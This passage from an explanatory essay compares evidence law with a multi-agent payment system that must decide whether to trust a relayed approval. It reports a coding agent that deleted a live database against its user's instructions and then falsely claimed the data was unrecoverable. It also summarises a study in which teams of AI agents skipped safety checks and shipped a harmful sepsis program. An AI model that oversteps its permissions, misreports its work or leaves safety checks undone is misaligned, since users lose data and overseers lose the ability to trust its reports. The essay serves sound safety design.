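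Roth's view fits the invoice agent better. The agent applies the same model and instructions to every bill, so an error rate is a good way to judge that part of its work. But for invoice 2207 it also had to decide what Dana meant by "looks right", and its record on ordinary invoices is little evidence of whether it understood her. The payment agent needs Dana's exact words as well as the error rate.

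Welton is more specific about which test suits which machine. At a 2019 trial in Pennsylvania, prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system, to show that Angelo Weeden had fired twice at a particular place and time. An appeals court said nobody could cross-examine the report's author because a computer had generated the report automatically. Welton replies that the court could have given Weeden the system's error rates or let him call its programmers. One Massachusetts police station had reported that ShotSpotter worked less than half the time, and the company's employees routinely altered its results when police asked them to.

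Source code probably wouldn't have helped Weeden much, since ShotSpotter relies on patterns it learned from data. Access to the code might have helped defendants in cases that used PopStats, a program that calculates the strength of DNA matches. In 2015, the FBI found an error in PopStats that dated from 1999 and had affected thousands of cases.

Dana's payment system contains both a language model and an ordinary code gate that checks signatures and limits. A tester would learn very little from the source code around the model about why it reported an approval, and would learn more from error rates and reruns. But an engineer who reads the gate's code might find the line that lets a bad payment through.

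### A human witness for the machine

All of these substitutes assume that the purpose of questioning is to find out whether a statement is reliable. Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation* (Wake Forest Law Review), argues that a person on trial also has a dignitary interest in facing a human accuser who must acknowledge them and answer their questions. Neither source code nor a machine that never made a mistake could satisfy that interest.

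Coleman would therefore exclude a machine's accusation from a criminal trial unless prosecutors call a "proximate witness", a person closely enough connected with the system to speak for it. Judges would consider the person's involvement, knowledge, responsibility and ability to represent the system. For evidence from robots that collect DNA samples, prosecutors might only need to call someone who helped design the robots and is responsible for maintaining them. For a fully automated laboratory report, a court might require a person to have reviewed the result before anyone used it. Coleman expects that a clear rule would lead companies to design their systems with such a witness in mind.

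The argument about dignity doesn't apply to Dana's invoice, because nobody is accusing her of anything, but the part about responsibility does. If a named employee has to answer for the invoice agent, that person has a reason to worry about its false claims, which is some of what an oath provides. The arrangement could still easily become a formality. Roth warns that human experts sometimes just read out a machine's result, so that the result seems to have been cross-examined when it hasn't. An employee who certifies 500 approvals a day without reading them would be no better. It would make more sense for the employee to vouch for things they can know, such as which tests the agent passed and who last changed its instructions.

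### Proposed Rule 707

The federal rule-makers' proposal for machine evidence is closer to Roth's approach than to Coleman's. Under the first version of Rule 707, published in August 2025, a party that offered a machine's output without an expert would have had to show that the output met the reliability standards for expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters disagreed about whether an expert should always have to explain the system, and some thought it was too early for any rule.

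The committee's May 2026 redraft covers only artificial intelligence. It would normally require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances it would let a judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The side offering the evidence would also have to give notice, so the other side could prepare.

The draft note includes several questions that Dana's company could ask about an agent:

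- Has anyone validated the system in conditions similar to this case?
- What records does the system keep, what does it delete, and can someone reproduce its output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the other side get access to it?

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its method hasn't been shown to be reliable. That would be a serious problem for language models, but the note allows a party to overcome it with studies that show a low error rate. The other side could also point to the system's inconsistent earlier outputs, much as Rule 806 lets a party attack the credibility of an absent declarant. Rerunning a language model could produce many such inconsistencies.

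None of this is law, and the committee that supervises all the federal rules decided in June 2026 not to act on the proposal for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The redraft would need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Rule 707 is not among the amendments open for comment until 15 February 2027. A notice from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana lists only two evidence rules, 104 and 902. Officials are reportedly close to shelving the project, so Rule 707 may never be adopted.

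Even if it were, it probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent's message. The draft applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it, such as a judgement that two faces match. Whether Dana approved a payment is an ordinary question of fact.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed a different solution that would cover it. He would widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, then use the existing framework to decide which of them to admit. His concern is that no rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives the abstract of his forthcoming Harvard Law Review article.

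The committee and Roth doubt that hearsay law fits machines, since nobody can cross-examine a machine in the usual way. Bellin could fairly reply that the hearsay rule was made for speakers whom nobody can question, including dead ones. He writes about trials, not messages between agents, but his proposal would remove the objection that an agent's message can't be hearsay because an agent isn't a person.

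If Dana's case went to court under Bellin's definition, the invoice agent's statement "Dana approved $4,800" would be hearsay. Dana's own "go ahead" would still need no exception, because it is a verbal act. The lawyers would have to argue about whether the agent's report of it deserved an exception. Their best evidence would probably be the agent's error rate and the results of any reruns.

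## Who decides when there is no judge and no time?

In court, a judge would hear lawyers argue over whether the invoice agent's report deserved a hearsay exception, and might take weeks to rule. The payment agent may receive the report at 10:02 and send the money at 10:03. In that minute it does jobs that a court would divide among several people. It reads the message, decides whether to count it as evidence and whether to believe it, and acts on it.

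### Sending the jury out

In a jury trial, the judge decides whether evidence is admissible. The judge usually has to know what the evidence is to decide, so the rules are meant to keep the jury from learning it in the process. Rule 104(c) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025) requires the judge to hold any hearing on the admissibility of a confession where the jury can't hear it, and to do the same for other evidence if justice requires. If the judge excludes the mechanic's warning about the brakes, the jurors may never hear about the warning or the mechanic.

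Sometimes a witness blurts out the warning anyway, and the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. Appeals courts have repeatedly accepted this as a sufficient remedy, although *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* cites research finding that jurors don't follow such instructions.

Many trials have no jury, so the judge both rules on the evidence and decides the case, after hearing everything either side tried to introduce. Courts have mostly assumed that a judge's training makes this safe. The payment agent is in a similar position, so it matters whether that assumption is right.

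### Judges who have already heard it

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested whether 265 American judges at five conferences could disregard information they weren't supposed to use. The judges decided short written cases as if sitting without a jury. Some saw only the basic facts, and others also saw that information. In five of the seven cases, the second group first had to rule on whether the extra information could be used, and for those cases the table counts only the judges who ruled against using it.

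| What the judges should have ignored | Decisions without it | Decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| An injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award of $1.4 million | $612,000 |
| The same man's demand for $10 million | Average award of $808,000 | $2.2 million |
| A private talk with a lawyer that undermined the plaintiff's claim | 56% ruled for the plaintiff | 29% |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49% convicted | 20% |
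| A plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | 78 months in prison | 86 months |
| Drugs and a gun that police found in a search | 24% thought the search justified | 28% |
| A confession that police obtained after refusing the suspect a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

The judges seem to have ignored the confession and the result of the search, but the other information influenced them, even when they had just excluded it. The settlement demands shifted the whole range of awards, though the medians moved less than the averages. The median award fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high one. The old convictions had an effect of borderline statistical significance. The groups were small, so the study would probably have missed a real difference of ten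 percentage points in the search case.

Wistrich and colleagues doubt that the judges chose to use the information out of fairness, because the settlement demands pulled awards both up and down. It is hard to see why a man who lost an arm would deserve less money because he asked for less.

They tentatively suggest that judges may take more care when they expect someone to check their decision, which would explain the two exceptions. A higher court is fairly likely to review a conviction or a ruling on a search, and much less likely to review the size of an award. If that is right, it is a bad sign for decisions that nobody reviews, which would include most of a payment agent's.

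A judge sitting alone still has some protections that the agent lacks. Lawyers for both sides argue about the evidence, and the judge can withdraw. Several judges in the study wrote that they would withdraw from the case with the private legal advice, and one added a "recuse self" box to the form and ticked it. The judge also doesn't collect the money. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 62(a), the winner of a federal lawsuit normally has to wait 30 days before enforcing a judgment, which gives the loser time to object. When the payment agent decides in favour of the printing company, the money can leave within seconds.

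Wistrich and colleagues recommend that one judge handle settlement talks and another try the case. Dana's company could likewise have one agent read the messages and another decide on the payment. But when several agents share a job, each may leave the checking to the others.

### When any agent could check

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

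The teams chose much less safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with two weaker models.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts to find out why. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to find that it was sending sick patients home. When an agent on a team did notice, it was less likely to try to fix the problem. A check by any of the nine agents would have counted, so the teams had more chances to pass this test.

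Across all five models, programs from single agents scored 24 points higher. The difference fell to four points after a statistical adjustment for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is what one would expect if the missing checks caused the gap, but it doesn't prove that they did.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the score by 26 points over the basic team, though the results were uneven on two models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager and raised the score by 32 points.

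The second task was to build a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. The gaps were smaller, between 3 and 17 points, and missing checks consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks didn't involve messages about approvals, so the evidence is only indirect for Dana's case. Still, the same thing could easily happen there. The assistant might leave the checking to the payment agent, while the payment agent assumes the invoice agent has already asked Dana.

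Courts avoid this problem because Rule 104(a) assigns the decision to the judge. Dana's company could similarly make one agent responsible for confirming approvals. It would be safer if that agent could stop payments but not make them. The safety lead in the study could change anything, and if Dana's agent had similar power, an attacker would only have to fool that one agent.

### A gate at the moment of payment

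The agent in charge of approvals would still be a language model that persuasive messages could sway. A gate doesn't have this weakness because it is ordinary software that compares a few fields and ignores all other text.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, uses an accident to show why the check has to be outside the model. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The agent could do this because the instruction was only text and its password for the live database still worked. It then falsely said that nobody could restore the data.

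In the slides' design, Dana's approval of the $4,800 payment would last 15 minutes. If she gave it at 10:00, the gate might make these checks just before the money left:

| Check | What Dana approved | What would stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay invoice 2207 into the printing company's usual account | The bank instruction names another account |
| Amount | $4,800 | The instruction says $4,801 |
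| Freshness | One payment, before 10:15 | The approval has expired, someone has already used it, or the company has put the invoice on hold |
| Authority | Dana's signature | Dana has revoked her key or no longer controls this budget |

If one of these facts has changed since Dana approved the payment, the gate blocks it and sends her a new request that shows what changed. If she doesn't answer, the payment stays blocked. UT Austin warns developers never to treat an unavailable person as having given permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents give people fewer opportunities to intervene when something goes wrong. The new request may be Dana's last opportunity before the money leaves.

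The gate restores only part of the division between judge and jury, because the payment agent has still read "Dana approved $4,800" and may treat it as true. The gate resembles a judge who overrules a verdict because no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence. The gate protects Dana only if the payment agent has no other way to send money.

A fixed rule also discourages false claims. Wistrich and colleagues point out that flexible standards encourage lawyers to show the judge doubtful evidence in the hope that it will be admitted, whereas a clear rule gives them less reason to try. If the gate rejects every payment over $500 without Dana's signature, the invoice agent gains nothing by describing her approval in convincing detail.

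However, the gate can't determine whether a permitted payment is wise. The printing company may have doubled its prices, or Dana's colleague may have ordered the same brochures last week. A $480 invoice for boxes that never arrived would pass every check if the invoice agent had a valid delegation token for up to $500. Someone still has to weigh uncertain evidence to answer questions like these.

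### Refuse, ask or pay

Suppose Dana's company has no such gate, and the payment agent has only the invoice agent's message. It can refuse, ask Dana or pay. A correct payment is worth $50 to the company, perhaps because of a discount for paying early. A wrong payment loses $4,800. Asking Dana costs $5 of her time and settles the matter. If *p* is the chance that she really approved, the average results are:

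- **Refuse:** 0
- **Ask:** 50*p* − 5
- **Pay:** 50*p* − 4,800(1 − *p*)

Asking is better than refusing if 50*p* is more than 5, which means that *p* is above 10%. Paying is better than asking if

4,800(1 − *p*) < 5,

which means that *p* is above about 99.9%. In other words, the agent should pay without asking only if the expected loss from a wrong payment is less than the cost of the question.

If the agent is 90% sure, it loses an average of $435 by paying and gains $40 by asking. Paying is justified only if the odds that Dana approved are better than 959 to 1. Five agreeing agents, each right 90% of the time, would not be enough if there were even a 1% chance that they were all repeating one answer, because their agreement would then give odds of only about 588 to 1.

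It is also very hard to show that a source is 99.9% reliable. Dana's company would have to check about 2,900 of the invoice agent's reports and find no errors to be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was low enough. Even that wouldn't show how reliable the agent is when suppliers set out to deceive it.

Judges use a much lower threshold to decide whether evidence is admissible. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the facts behind such a ruling need only be more likely than not, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has proposed adding this standard to Rule 104(a). A payment agent that paid whenever an approval was just over 50% likely would lose an average of about $2,400 each time. The lower standard works for judges because admitting a statement doesn't decide the case. The jury can still disbelieve it, and the other side can still answer it.

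The limits move if the company can reverse a payment or if Dana is slow to reply:

| Situation | Refuse | Ask Dana | Pay without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Below 10% | 10% to 99.9% | Above 99.9% |
| The bank recovers nine wrong payments in ten | Below 10% | 10% to 99.0% | Above 99.0% |
| The company can reverse any wrong payment for $40 | Below 10% | 10% to 87.5% | Above 87.5% |
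| Waiting for Dana uses up $30 of the $50 benefit | Below 25% | 25% to 99.3% | Above 99.3% |
| Dana can't answer until the whole benefit is gone | Below 99.0% | Never | Above 99.0% |

Being able to reverse a payment cheaply makes a large difference to when the agent should pay, but urgency makes surprisingly little. If there is no time to ask Dana, the threshold for paying drops only from 99.9% to 99.0%, and the agent should refuse below that. This matters because people who send fake invoices often insist that there is no time to check.

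The calculation assumes that Dana's answer is always right. Suppose she is tired of these questions and clicks "yes" to 1% of the payments she never approved. Asking then costs an average of $48 whenever the claim is false, and the point at which asking becomes better than refusing rises from 10% to 54%. A payment agent strictly instructed to distrust everything may refer every request to a person, which could tire Dana and make her answers less reliable. The company should save its questions for payments where a mistake would be expensive.

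### Warrants and grand juries

Outside trials, many legal decisions are made quickly and on second-hand information, which is probably the best reply to the objection that agents have no time for a judge. Rule 1101(d) exempts search warrants, grand juries, bail decisions, sentencing and many other proceedings from nearly all the evidence rules, including the rule against hearsay. It also exempts the judge's own rulings on whether to admit evidence, so a judge may rely on hearsay when making them.

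The Supreme Court has been quite lenient about such evidence. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police had an anonymous letter that accused a couple of selling drugs and said the wife would drive to Florida, where the husband would fly to meet the car and drive it back loaded with drugs. Officers confirmed that he had flown to Florida and set off north by car the next morning, and a judge issued a search warrant. Courts had previously asked separately how an informant knew something and why anyone should believe them. The letter alone established neither. The Court still upheld the warrant, because all the circumstances together gave a "fair probability" that officers would find evidence of a crime.

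In *Costello v. United States* (1956), a grand jury charged Frank Costello with tax evasion after hearing only three investigators, who summarised other people's evidence. The Court held that hearsay alone could support the charge. At a preliminary hearing, a judge decides whether there is enough evidence to continue with a case. There too, a detective may present the whole case without calling the real witnesses, according to *§ 3.03 Pretrial Stages*, a guide for lawyers.

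These proceedings resemble the payment agent's situation much more closely than a trial does. They are fast, and only one side is present at a warrant application or before a grand jury. *Gates* also suggests that the agent can test a relayed claim by looking for details that it can confirm elsewhere and that an impostor wouldn't know. The correct invoice number would prove very little, because it is printed on the invoice. A mention of a call between Dana and the warehouse would be stronger evidence if the call later turned up in the phone records.

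Hearsay is acceptable at these early stages largely because a stricter stage may follow. A grand jury can only charge someone, and at Costello's trial the prosecution called 144 witnesses, whom his lawyers could cross-examine. Anyone who wants a search warrant also has to persuade a judge who isn't part of the investigation. No comparable check follows when a payment agent accepts a message and sends the money.

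The later stage doesn't always repair the damage, though, and the law sometimes accepts permanent harm based on second-hand evidence. A court can exclude what the police found, but it can't undo the search of someone's home. Under *United States v. Leon* (1984), it often can't exclude the evidence either if the officers reasonably relied on a warrant that turned out to be invalid. At sentencing, hearsay can add years to a prison term, although the defendant has already had a trial or pleaded guilty and a lawyer can dispute the claims.

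Later review also works only if reviewers judge the decision on what was known at the time. In the study of judges, those who knew that a search had uncovered drugs and a gun were barely more likely to call it justified than those who had to decide beforehand (28% against 24%). Someone auditing Dana's payments might also be able to set the outcome aside and criticise the agent for paying on weak evidence, even when the invoice turned out to be genuine.

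Dana's company can copy the two stages. When the invoice agent reports an approval, the payment agent could set aside $4,800, prepare the bank instruction and ask Dana to confirm. The money would leave only after she signed, and the reservation would lapse if she didn't reply. If a correct reservation saves $10 of work and a mistaken one costs $2, the payment agent should reserve the money if the approval has more than a 17% chance of being real. A report that is far too weak to justify a payment can therefore justify a reservation. The company would still need to limit how much money agents can reserve at once, or an attacker could tie up Dana's whole budget with false claims.
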